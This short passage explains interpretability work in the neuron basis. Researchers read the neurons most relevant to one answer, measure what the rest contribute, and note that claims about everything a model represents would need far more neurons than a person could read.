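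With the neuron basis, researchers can shorten an explanation and measure how much accuracy they lose. They can read the few dozen neurons that matter most to one answer, check how much the rest contribute, and add more if the remainder is too large. This may take an afternoon for a claim about a single answer. But a claim about everything the model represents would require reading hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, not counting attention, and only another AI system could read them all.
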